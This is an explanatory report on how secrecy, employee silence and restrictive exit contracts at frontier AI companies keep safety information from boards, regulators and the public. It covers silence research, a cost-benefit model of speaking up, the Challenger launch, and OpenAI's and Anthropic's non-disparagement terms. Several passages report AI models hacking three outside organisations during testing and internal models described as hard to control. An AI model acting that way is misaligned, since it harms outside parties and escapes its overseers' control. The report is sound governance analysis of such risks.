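# Secrecy, fear and corporate silence as governance risks in frontier AI development

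## What AI companies know and why others depend on their staff

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and computer code, answer technical questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Before a company releases a model, its staff test it, look for ways it could cause harm, and decide whether the remaining danger is acceptable. So most of the evidence about that danger starts out inside the company. Regulators, researchers and the public learn of it when the company publishes it or when someone who works there passes it on.

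This situation, in which one party to a decision knows much more than the others, is usually called information asymmetry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, lists it as one of four groups of obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they leave much of this unpublished. Some of their reasons are good: describing training data in detail may give away intellectual property or make the model easier to attack. But withholding these details can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies.

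### What stays inside

Staff at AI companies test models for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or could break into a computer network unaided. Companies usually publish a summary in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model, and some publish longer risk reports. Anthropic redacted some text from its *Sabotage Risk Report* for its model Claude Opus 4.6, partly because that text would help people misuse the model and partly because it would reveal commercially sensitive details. Anthropic's technical employees could read the full version, and the company promised it to some outside reviewers. A report without redactions isn't necessarily easier to check. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined part of another Anthropic risk report, from February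 2026. METR found no specific redactions there to comment on, but noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring.

Companies also know what their unreleased models can do. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Using a model for a company's own work without offering it to the public is called internal deployment. Anthropic rated Model 2 "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release. By November the gap seemed much wider. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*,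 drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in tests. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Security failures are often recorded only in a company's logs. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that Anthropic discovered the hacks of three outside organisations by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs, which nobody else could have done. Two months later, Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands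 of incidents, many of them not yet public. But the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, some of them designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Mills's sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the incidents. For now, only people with access to the logs can judge how many of the incidents are cause for concern.

Launch decisions are the hardest to see from outside. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding that it posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September the company had announced that it would soon release Astra broadly. It said that the model had reached the "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead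 of IPOs* (2026). Outsiders know about the two announcements, but OpenAI also knows which safeguards persuaded the people who decided and whether anyone in the room objected. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone outside the company to validate such a decision before release.

Inside knowledge may be worth less than one would think. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the research group Redwood Research, the safety researcher Buck guessed that working at a frontier AI company would help about as much as knowing now what well-connected outsiders will know in two and a half months. Companies divide their secrets between teams, and employees have to wait for news of rival companies like everybody else. Buck estimated that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive.

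That estimate may not apply to regulators or to other periods. Buck talks to company researchers constantly and hears gossip that a civil servant in a regulator's office mostly does not. It is also a guess about a period when competition pushed companies to release models soon after finishing them. Buck expected the gap to grow if one company got far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals, and thought the companies might be most secretive when the information mattered most.

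### Whether the strongest models will stay inside

Researchers in the field have been asked about this directly. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from frontier AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One question was what companies would do with a model that could significantly speed up AI research itself: sell it, or keep it? Twenty people gave a clear answer. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected public release, while the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. (The paper's abstract has a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such models for their own use.)

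The reasons on each side were mostly commercial. In 12 interviews, people argued that releasing the model would speed up competitors. In 10, they pointed out that computing power is scarce, so chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Those who expected release said that companies depend on investors' money and have to show revenue, a point that also came up in 10 interviews. Some expected governments to step in. A few doubted that companies could keep secrets at all, given how often staff change employers.

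The interviews show how people close to the decision reason, but they can't support a forecast with a probability attached. The researchers invited 182 people and 25 agreed, the sample was not random, and an AI model sorted the answers into categories. One participant expected companies to hold back their strongest model and sell cheaper ones derived from it. In late 2026, Mills's sources described strong models kept in-house and weaker ones on sale, but they gave a different reason, which was that staff doubted the strong models were safe to release.

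### The route of a warning

Here, an insider is a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a company's systems or conduct. Whistleblowing is when an insider tells someone who could act, inside or outside the company, about wrongdoing or danger. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* distinguishes three levels of recipient: the employer, a government body, and anyone else, most often the press. In practice, a warning may go from a colleague to a manager, then to an internal reporting channel such as a hotline, then to the board of directors, and then to a regulator, a journalist and the public. An insider can skip steps, and a warning can stop at any of them.

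A safety warning can fail to reach a company's directors and its regulator even when nobody lies or makes threats. Suppose an engineer notices that a test of whether a new model can break into computer networks ran with some of the model's tools switched off. The model scored low, and that score is in the launch file. She mentions the problem to a colleague, who assumes the security team knows. She tells her manager, who agrees that it should be fixed but puts a rerun on the list for the next model, because this one launches on Thursday. The warning goes no further. The directors see the low score on a slide and the regulator gets it in a report, both without the warning. Fear is only one of the reasons people keep quiet, and this engineer may not be afraid at all.

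An employee whose warning has been stopped could take it to the company's internal whistleblowing channel, if she has heard of it. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that interviews with current and former insiders revealed gaps in what employees know about such arrangements. If the channel leads back to the executive who wants the launch, the warning may stop again. The board might listen, but directors depend on executives for most of what they know.

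Her contracts also restrict what she can say outside the company. A non-disclosure agreement forbids her to share confidential information, which surely includes the test result. A non-disparagement agreement, if she has signed one, forbids her to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts. Some of her pay may be vested equity, a share in the company's value that she has already earned. If the company can cancel that equity or stop her from selling it, speaking could cost her a great deal of money. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that OpenAI published its policy on internal reports in October 2024, after a public row over highly restrictive non-disclosure agreements.

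An employee who raises a concern may also face retaliation, such as being fired, passed over for promotion or shut out of interesting work. California's general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a violation of law to the government or within the company. But LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that the statute does not cover serious risks to public safety that break no law. A badly run test may well be legal.

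Some AI insiders do share what they know with the public. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has documented 6 cases in which insiders spoke under their own names and 16 in which they stayed anonymous, and it observes that anonymous reports through journalists now far outpace public disclosure. The evidence in Mills's November article also reached the public through unnamed sources and one reporter. After the article appeared, US Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees concerned, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

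### Why incomplete reports are a governance risk

Much of the regulation of frontier AI requires a company to take a precaution only if its model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The company itself runs the test for that capability. If the test is faulty, or someone leaves out the result, the precaution is never triggered and the company appears to be following the rules. The regulator may be unable to tell an incomplete report from a complete one. In the invented case, the low score means that nobody adds safeguards against hacking.

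Recent laws require developers to give regulators some information about the models they use internally, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that it remains unclear what specific information they should provide. The companies' voluntary promises are even weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety plans, gave one plan half marks for sharing information with governments and other companies. The developer said only that it would "aim to" inform the authorities, and only where a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Regulators also cannot fill the gap by studying the products from outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent assessment of the companies, warns that external information is often misleading and may not reveal major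 risks.

Outsiders can miss gaps in a company's safeguards. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on traffic from contractors, about 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside tester using the ordinary product in those months would presumably have found the filters working. The gap is publicly known because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report. The disclosure counts in the company's favour and is evidence that companies sometimes publish things that embarrass them, but it doesn't show how often they decide not to.

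Energy companies offer an older precedent for withholding information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recalls that they had unique insight into how fossil fuels affect the climate and did not fully share it with policymakers or the public. When a company's formal reports are incomplete, its staff are often the only other people who know what is missing, so there is a case for protecting those who speak. They are an imperfect substitute for complete reports, since each sees only part of the company.

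### The trouble with measuring silence

It is hard to know how often warnings stop, because silence leaves no record, and this affects all the evidence on the subject. The engineer in the invented case would be missing from any list of whistleblowers because she never went outside the company. Survey researchers would find her only if they could reach her and she chose to reply, and if they asked whether she had ever raised a safety concern at work, she could truthfully answer yes. A lawyer reading her contracts would learn what she had promised, but not whether the promise held her back. Psychologists can give volunteers a made-up dilemma and watch who speaks up, but the volunteers don't hold equity or face an imminent launch.

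Known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only those in which somebody eventually talked. AIWI's 22 cases are an unknown fraction of the total. If the count doubles next year, the companies may have become more dangerous, staff may have become braver, or more reporters may be calling them. Internal figures have the same problem. A company whose hotline received no reports last year may have had nothing to report, or its staff may not have known the hotline existed.

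## Theory: how silence differs from fear

If nobody calls a company's hotline, employees could be too afraid to use it, or they could have given up on it. Writers on AI companies use phrases like "culture of fear" and "speak-up culture" loosely, and seem to have no agreed definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, gives xAI 75% for a strong speak-up culture, and quotes in support two sentences in which xAI promises its staff anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Those promises are weak evidence that anyone at xAI speaks up.

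The definitions here draw on workplace research. In a culture of fear, people have something to report but hold back because they expect punishment. In a culture of silence, concerns go unspoken for any reason. People may be afraid, but they may also keep quiet out of habit, think that speaking is pointless, know only a fragment of the facts, or have nobody to tell. Corporate silence is a company's decision not to disclose what it knows. The public may hear nothing even when staff have told their managers everything without fear.

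### Why employees keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, asked why employees across a whole organisation withhold information about its problems. In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of the article, they put much of the blame on managers. Managers dislike bad news about their own decisions, especially from subordinates. Many also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. So they give employees few ways to report bad news and react badly when they do. Employees compare their experiences and come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both.

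That belief can be wrong. Morrison and Milliken describe an employee who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that he missed it because he dissented, and as they spread the story, people whom nobody has threatened stop speaking up. This is a chilling effect, in which seeing what happened to one person discourages others from speaking, whatever the employer intended. Rumour can also make speaking up seem more futile than it is. If managers ignore a few comments on one policy, staff may conclude that managers ignore all comments.

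*Employee silence* (Pinder and Harlos, 2001) distinguishes quiescence, the silence of employees who think speaking is dangerous, from acquiescence, the silence of those who think it is useless. A quiescent employee knows that something is wrong and that things could be different, and is often angry as well as afraid. An acquiescent employee accepts the situation as normal and barely thinks about alternatives. According to Psych Safety's *Employee Silence*, a summary on a website about speaking up at work, Pinder and Harlos expected a small outside event to be enough to get quiescent people talking, while acquiescent people would need a large and public one. They illustrated this with the wave of assault and harassment allegations in the Canadian military in 1998, when the first published accounts showed other victims that they were not alone.

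Pinder and Harlos counted employees as silent if they withheld their views from people who could change things. An engineer who complains only to her friends is still silent in this sense. However, their chapter has no original data and covers only people who have been treated unjustly themselves. An AI engineer with a doubtful test result has usually not been treated unjustly, so she may have less of the anger that pushes quiescent people to speak.

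Van Dyne, Ang and Botero sorted silence by motive in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* (2003). Defensive silence comes from fear, acquiescent silence from resignation, and prosocial silence from a wish to benefit colleagues or the organisation. An employee at an AI company who keeps the details of a dangerous capability to herself, because publishing them would help someone misuse it, is silent for a prosocial reason, and nobody should discourage it. But prosocial silence can also do harm, as when an employee hides a faulty test to spare the colleague who ran it.

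Knoll and van Dick's *Do I Hear the Whistle…?* added opportunistic silence, which is keeping quiet for one's own advantage. Employees who own shares in an AI company have an obvious reason to do this if a delayed launch would lower the share price. People who keep quiet for different reasons look the same from outside. Van Dyne and her co-authors argued that observers misjudge the motives for silence more often than the motives for speech. According to Psych Safety's summary, this is because a silent person gives observers nothing to interpret. A manager can therefore mistake a frightened employee for a loyal one, or assume that someone who has given up on speaking is content.

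Fear also works in different ways depending on how strong it is and how much time the person has to respond, according to *Silenced by Fear* (Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues, 2009). A very frightened person with only seconds to respond may freeze. With strong fear and more time, or mild fear and little time, people fall back on a ready-made rule, such as never contradicting the boss in a meeting. Only a mildly frightened person with plenty of time weighs the risks and benefits of speaking up. After enough episodes, keeping quiet can become a habit that persists without new fear. Psych Safety's summary warns that observers can mistake this habit for resignation.

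The best-known term in this literature is psychological safety. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), a study of 51 work teams, defines it as a shared belief among a team's members that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". This differs from cohesion, because cohesive groups can suppress disagreement, as Psych Safety's summary notes. The term also applies only within the team, so an engineer may trust her team completely and still expect to lose her job if she calls a regulator. A team can also be safe in Edmondson's sense and raise no alarm because none of its members has seen the problem.

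### Structural secrecy and the Challenger launch

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a failure of this last kind. The space shuttle Challenger broke up after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* summarises her findings from interviews and more than 200,000 documents. She found that NASA managers had followed the agency's rules and that nobody had meant to hide anything. The accepted explanation had been that the managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, knowingly broke safety rules and overruled their engineers.

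She uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure, and its relations with its regulators, keep people from knowing what goes on inside it. Departments can't see each other's work. Specialists use language that others can't follow, and summaries for executives leave things out. Rules that require staff to share more information can make matters worse, because the paper piles up unread. NASA had several layers of review to guard against this. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on briefings from the engineers who worked on them, so they could only challenge what those engineers presented.

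The engineers responsible for the booster rockets had a different problem. The boosters had come back damaged from several earlier flights. Each time, the engineers analysed the damage, found a local cause and judged the risk acceptable, until flying with damage was routine. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. By their own standards, the engineers had little to warn about, so they weren't suppressing a warning.

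On the evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites held a teleconference about the unusually cold forecast. Engineers at the contractor that built the boosters recommended against launching, but the contractor's administrators reversed the recommendation during a private discussion off the line. People at the other two sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people at those sites expected the launch to be stopped. Some participants withheld relevant information out of deference or because they hadn't worked on the boosters recently. One engineer feared a catastrophe but said nothing, because under NASA's norms it wasn't that engineer's place to speak. After the disaster, two investigators plotted temperature against damage for every launch and found a clear link with cold, using data the engineers had but had never charted that way.

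Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, uses the case to argue against the idea that disasters happen because people are too scared to talk, since the engineers did speak. That's largely right, but fear was also present. Vaughan writes that NASA's managers challenged the contractor's analysis unusually harshly and intimidated its staff. Fear is best read as part of the explanation, because removing the intimidation might have helped, but the chart still would not have been drawn.

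Frontier AI companies have some of the same features. They divide secrets between teams, as Buck described, and their directors and regulators mostly see summaries of tests that others ran.

### A simple model of the decision to speak

For an employee who does know about a danger, a small calculation helps to separate fear from futility. Let p be the chance that her report changes anything, and B the value of that change to her. Let q be the chance of retaliation, C what retaliation would cost her, and k the effort of reporting. She speaks when

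p × B > q × C + k

The left side is what she expects to gain and the right side what she expects to lose.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that she would give up $300,000 to stop a dangerous launch and that her report has a 20% chance of stopping it. Her expected gain is $60,000. Retaliation would cost her $2 million in lost pay and shares, and she puts its chance at 10%, so her expected loss is $200,000. The lawyer and the lost weekends add $10,000, bringing the total to $210,000. This is more than her expected gain, so she keeps quiet.

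Fear causes her silence in a fairly exact sense, because without the threat of retaliation she would weigh $60,000 against a cost of $10,000, and she would speak. A law could also get her to speak without removing the threat entirely. If it cut the expected loss from retaliation to $40,000, her total cost would be $50,000, which is still less than $60,000. The law could do this by making retaliation rarer (lowering q to 0.02) or by compensating her for most of the damage (lowering C to $400,000).

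Now suppose she thinks the report has only a 1% chance of changing anything. Her expected gain is $3,000, which is less than the effort of reporting. She stays silent even when q is zero, so no protection from retaliation will get her to report. With these numbers, p has to exceed about 3% before protection makes any difference.

In the invented case of the faulty hacking test, the engineer's colleague may keep quiet because he assumes the security team already knows, even though nobody has frightened him. If he puts the chance of that at 90%, his own report has only a 2% chance of changing anything instead of 20%, and the expected gain of $6,000 isn't worth the trouble. As more people learn about a problem, more of them can reason this way.

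Someone who never learned that the test was faulty, such as the director who sees the low score on a slide, has no decision to make, so p, q and k are irrelevant.

A higher p would also get the frightened employee to speak, even with the threat of retaliation unchanged, but only if it exceeded 70%. A regulator known for acting on nearly every report might therefore hear from frightened people too. Rewards have less effect than their size suggests, because the employee collects only if the report succeeds. To outweigh her fear, a reward would have to exceed $750,000 at p = 20% and $20 million at p = 1%.

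### Which remedy fits which cause

The model and the Challenger case together suggest these pairs of causes and remedies. For each pair, the last column lists what an observer should expect to find if that cause is the main one.

| Cause | In terms of the model | Remedy that fits | What an observer would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | p × B is above k but below q × C + k | Anonymity, legal protection, compensation | Reports rise when staff can report anonymously |
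| Futility | p × B is below k, even with no retaliation | A recipient with the power to act, who tells staff what came of earlier reports | Reports rise after someone visibly acts on one |
| Divided knowledge | Nobody has enough facts to face a decision | Inspectors or reviewers who can combine records from several teams | Staff answer questions freely, but only the combined answers reveal the danger |
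| Normalised danger | The employee sees little to gain, so B is near zero | Review by people from outside the group | Newcomers find the same evidence alarming |
| Corporate silence | Employees have already spoken, inside the company | Compulsory disclosure | Internal files contain warnings that the public reports lack |

Anonymity is the most obvious test for fear, but launching an anonymous hotline changes more than q. It lowers q, but it also makes reporting easier, which lowers k, and gives employees reason to think someone is listening, which raises p. If reports increase, any of the three changes could be responsible. A better test would add anonymity to an existing channel and change nothing else.

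If reports don't increase, staff may not believe that reporting is anonymous. In the worked example, the employee speaks only if q, her chance of being punished, falls from 10% to below 2.5%. If the company is sure to punish somebody and picks at random among those who knew the facts, q is that low only when more than 40 people knew, and far fewer may know about a particular faulty test.

Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, analyse a related leak. An employee reports in confidence to an outside auditor, the auditor soon visits the company, and the company works out who reported. They propose that the auditor choose whom to audit partly at random, so that any visit might be due to chance. The auditor sets a number, δ, and whatever the company believed beforehand, watching the audits raises its chance of correctly guessing whether a given report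 exists by at most δ/2. If δ is 0.1, a company that started at even odds would be right at most 55% of the time.

The protection relies on randomness, which sometimes sends the auditor to the wrong organisation. Richter and Kusner prove that the simplest scheme, in which the auditor sometimes ignores the reports and picks at random, can never beat purely random auditing by more than δ. Their own method adds noise to a running count of reports and does much better in simulations if the most-reported organisation is far enough ahead of the next. With a handful of frontier AI companies and few reports about each, that lead may often be too small. The guarantee also covers only the choice of whom to audit, so if the auditor asks about a test that only three people ran, the company can still guess who reported it.

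*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that an inspector could instead interview every employee for the same length of time, so that those with something to report don't stand out. It concedes that this may be impractical at companies with around 100,000 employees, but it should be easier at one with a few thousand. The interviews would also help to show why people had stayed silent. Those who describe a danger they had never reported were frightened, resigned or loyal, and the inspector can ask which. If nobody describes a danger but the inspector finds one by comparing their answers, the cause was divided knowledge.

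The timing of reports can also help show whether employees stayed silent out of fear or because they had given up on being heard. If Pinder and Harlos are right, a burst of reports after a minor event, such as one colleague's blog post, suggests that people were afraid and ready to talk. Reports that arrive mainly after people have left and sold their shares also suggest fear, particularly where a company could take the shares back, as OpenAI's exit terms once allowed. But an anonymous channel that goes unused in its first months doesn't rule out fear as the original cause, because employees for whom fearful silence has become a habit may ignore a new hotline just as those who had given up would.

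### Where the model fits badly

Many whistleblowers don't seem to reason like this. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, judged that at least 87% of the people they studied had acted at least partly for moral reasons. Someone who believes she has a duty to speak may do so even when she expects nothing to change. That duty could be given a value and added to the left side of the inequality, and if it were worth $160,000, the frightened employee in the example would report. Loyalty to colleagues could be added to the right side as a cost that an anonymous channel would not reduce. But with enough added terms the inequality would fit any behaviour, so it would no longer explain why people report or stay silent. Motives still matter for policy, and Beri and Baker cite earlier work in which Heyes and Kapur found that the best whistleblower policy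 depends on them.

The model also assumes that people calculate. Kish-Gephart and colleagues thought that people might deliberate before whistleblowing, when they have time to think, but not in the routine moments when they could object in a meeting and don't. Psych Safety's *Calculus of Voice* counters that a calculation too fast to notice is still a calculation. The speed probably does matter for choosing a remedy, because a lawyer's advice or a new statute can inform a decision that takes weeks but will hardly help an engineer who has three seconds to object in a meeting.

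Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan pooled earlier studies in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021) and found that how much people speak up is nearly independent of how much they withhold, so speaking and silence may also not be opposites. An employee can raise ten small problems a month and withhold a large one. She can also soften the large one by saying in a meeting that it "might be worth rerunning that test at some point". Under the model, this would count as speaking up, but the people deciding on the launch may not realise that they have heard a warning.

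Group norms are even harder to fit into a cost-benefit model. During the Challenger teleconference, the engineer who feared a catastrophe kept to NASA's rules about who could speak, and Vaughan doesn't describe the engineer weighing retaliation against the benefit of speaking up. She also criticizes cost-benefit models more broadly for taking people's preferences as given, when the workplace has already shaped what seems reasonable to them. An employee at an AI company whose colleagues all regard a certain kind of test failure as normal may never estimate p at all.

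Even an employee who does calculate is often unsure whether the danger is real. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the faulty test hid anything serious. If it didn't, her report achieves nothing, so p drops from 20% to 6% and her expected gain from $60,000 to $18,000. She would still speak if she had nothing to fear. But when she was certain, it was enough for the law to cut her expected loss from retaliation to $40,000. Now it would have to cut that loss to less than $8,000. Early warnings about AI systems tend to be uncertain, and a little fear is enough to keep an unsure employee quiet.

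## Contracts: exit agreements, confidentiality terms and the case for them

People who join a frontier AI company promise in writing to keep its secrets, and the company may ask them for more promises when they leave. These contracts are easier to examine than anything else that might keep insiders quiet, because some have leaked. The fullest leaked set is OpenAI's. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on 17 May that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. A second article in Vox reproduced the documents five days later.

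### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

OpenAI's employees held their equity as "units" in a holding company, under the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to sue over anything that had happened so far. If they didn't, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones. The release had to be acceptable to the company "in form and substance", which left OpenAI room to ask for more than a promise not to sue.

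The same contract let OpenAI's management choose who could sell equity in a tender offer, a sale that the company organises or approves. Staff at a private company have to wait for these sales because they can't sell their equity on a stock exchange. Management could also remove a member if it judged in good faith that their continued membership was materially adverse to the company's interests, and then cancel that person's units.

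The release came with a letter that OpenAI (2024) sent to employees who had resigned. In return for signing, they would keep their vested units, so OpenAI was offering them something they already had. Those who signed gave up all legal claims against the company, including claims about whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allows. They also agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". That promise had no end date and no exception for true statements.

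Another paragraph required the employee to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family the terms, but was liable if any of them disclosed them. OpenAI could take back the equity of anyone who broke these promises and claim damages and legal fees.

The release became void if the employee hadn't signed it within seven days, although the equity contract allowed 60. Vox quoted emails in which OpenAI refused to give people more time to find a lawyer. One read, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". When a former employee took legal advice and still declined to sign, OpenAI threatened in new papers to exclude him from future tender offers. He would still own his units but might never be able to turn them into money. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious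 and unusual".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed and that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox found three signatures by Altman on the 2023 equity contract. Kwon had signed the letter to departing staff, and the release was in the name of the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Altman could have signed a contract of more than 50 pages without noticing one clause. Kwon is less likely to have missed the condition in his letter, which is short and states it in one plain sentence.

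### Kokotajlo's refusal and the releases

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity at stake at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by the confidentiality promise he had made on joining, so refusing preserved only his freedom to give his opinions and to criticise OpenAI on the basis of public facts. Like his colleagues who signed, he could not lawfully publish an internal test result.

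On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to CNBC's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*. If so, Kokotajlo kept his equity, though he had expected to lose it when he made his decision. OpenAI also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

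That exception covers people whom OpenAI had also promised not to disparage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as "a majority" of past employees. Nobody has published a list of the rest. People usually have to negotiate for a mutual clause, so those not released may well include senior staff, who tend to know the most.

The released employees didn't all get the same terms. Some emails said that OpenAI did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, while others lifted only the promises not to disparage the company or solicit its staff. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post published shortly after the memo, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but found only five who had publicly reported being released. One former employee wanted to announce his release, then noticed that he still seemed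 to be bound not to mention the agreement. He asked the company for permission and got it, but others may have stayed quiet because of the same restriction.

According to Senator Warren's office (2024), OpenAI told a group of senators in a letter on 31 July that it had voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees. The word "all" makes this broader than the wording in May, but it is unclear whether OpenAI meant it to cover the mutual agreements.

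### Anthropic's severance agreements

In early July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that it had never tied the terms to vested equity, and that it had been removing them since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

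McCandlish also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his agreement had clearly forbidden him to discuss its existence or terms. Anthropic then said it did not deny having offered confidential agreements, that everyone could now talk about them, and that it would still honour mutual ones. The former employee reported that Anthropic had since released him completely.

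The stakes were much lower than at OpenAI. Companies usually offer severance pay to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who refuses to sign loses a few weeks' or months' pay they had not yet earned. Both clauses are common in start-ups' severance templates, so Anthropic may simply have included them without thinking about them. But the secrecy worked the same way. Anthropic began removing the terms after the reports about OpenAI, and told the public only when others raised the matter.

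### The complaint to the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices companies' dealings with investors. Its rule 21F-17 prohibits companies from impeding people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns*, 2024). One or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements under this rule, and their request became public in July 2024.

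In a letter to Altman, Senator Warren's office quoted four alleged violations. According to the allegations, the non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reports to the SEC, and employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. Employees also allegedly had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves allegedly broke securities law, and give up the money that Congress intended as an incentive for whistleblowers.

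The leaked release clearly supports the last of these, since the employee waived any financial recovery from an agency's proceedings. The release gives mixed evidence on consent. Paragraph 12 forbids any disclosure of proprietary information without written permission from the chief operating officer, but paragraph 5 says that nothing in the agreement stops an employee from giving information to a state or federal agency. A lawyer would probably have advised that a report to the SEC was allowed, but an employee with seven days and no lawyer could easily have concluded that it wasn't. OpenAI used several versions of its exit documents, and the complaint may rest partly on versions other than the leaked one.

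The SEC has punished companies over such wording before. In 2015 it sanctioned the contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to change its confidentiality statement, which required staff to get permission from company lawyers. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan paid $18 million over agreements that required clients to keep quiet.

Grassley (2024), a US senator, asked OpenAI how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how often the company had agreed. The answer would be useful, but a low number of requests would be ambiguous, because people who are afraid to talk to a regulator are unlikely to ask their employer's permission first. The employee handbook by then allowed reports to any government agency, and Warren's office asked whether the handbook or a contract prevails when the two conflict.

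Even a successful complaint would do little to protect most safety warnings, because the rule covers reports of securities violations, such as misleading investors. To be protected, the engineer with the faulty hacking test would have to argue that OpenAI deceived its shareholders in the launch file.

### Arbitration and current terms

Many companies also require employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. OpenAI's 2024 release included this requirement, and the company's terms for new staff still do. OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* (undated, online in March 2026) binds people once they submit a job application. It covers claims about whistleblowing and retaliation, except those that federal law exempts from compulsory arbitration, such as some claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud.

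The agreement doesn't directly silence anyone. Employees may report to any government agency and discuss a retaliation claim. It is also less harsh than the 2024 release, under which the loser normally paid the winner's legal fees. Now each side usually pays its own lawyers, and OpenAI pays most of the cost of the arbitrator.

Arbitration removes the public court file, where colleagues and journalists could read the evidence. Employees also can't combine their claims, and a ruling for one isn't binding in the next one's case. If three engineers said they were punished for the same warning, each would have to prove it separately. The secrecy could reduce the chilling effect, because staff might see fewer colleagues lose, or increase it, because they would also see fewer win.

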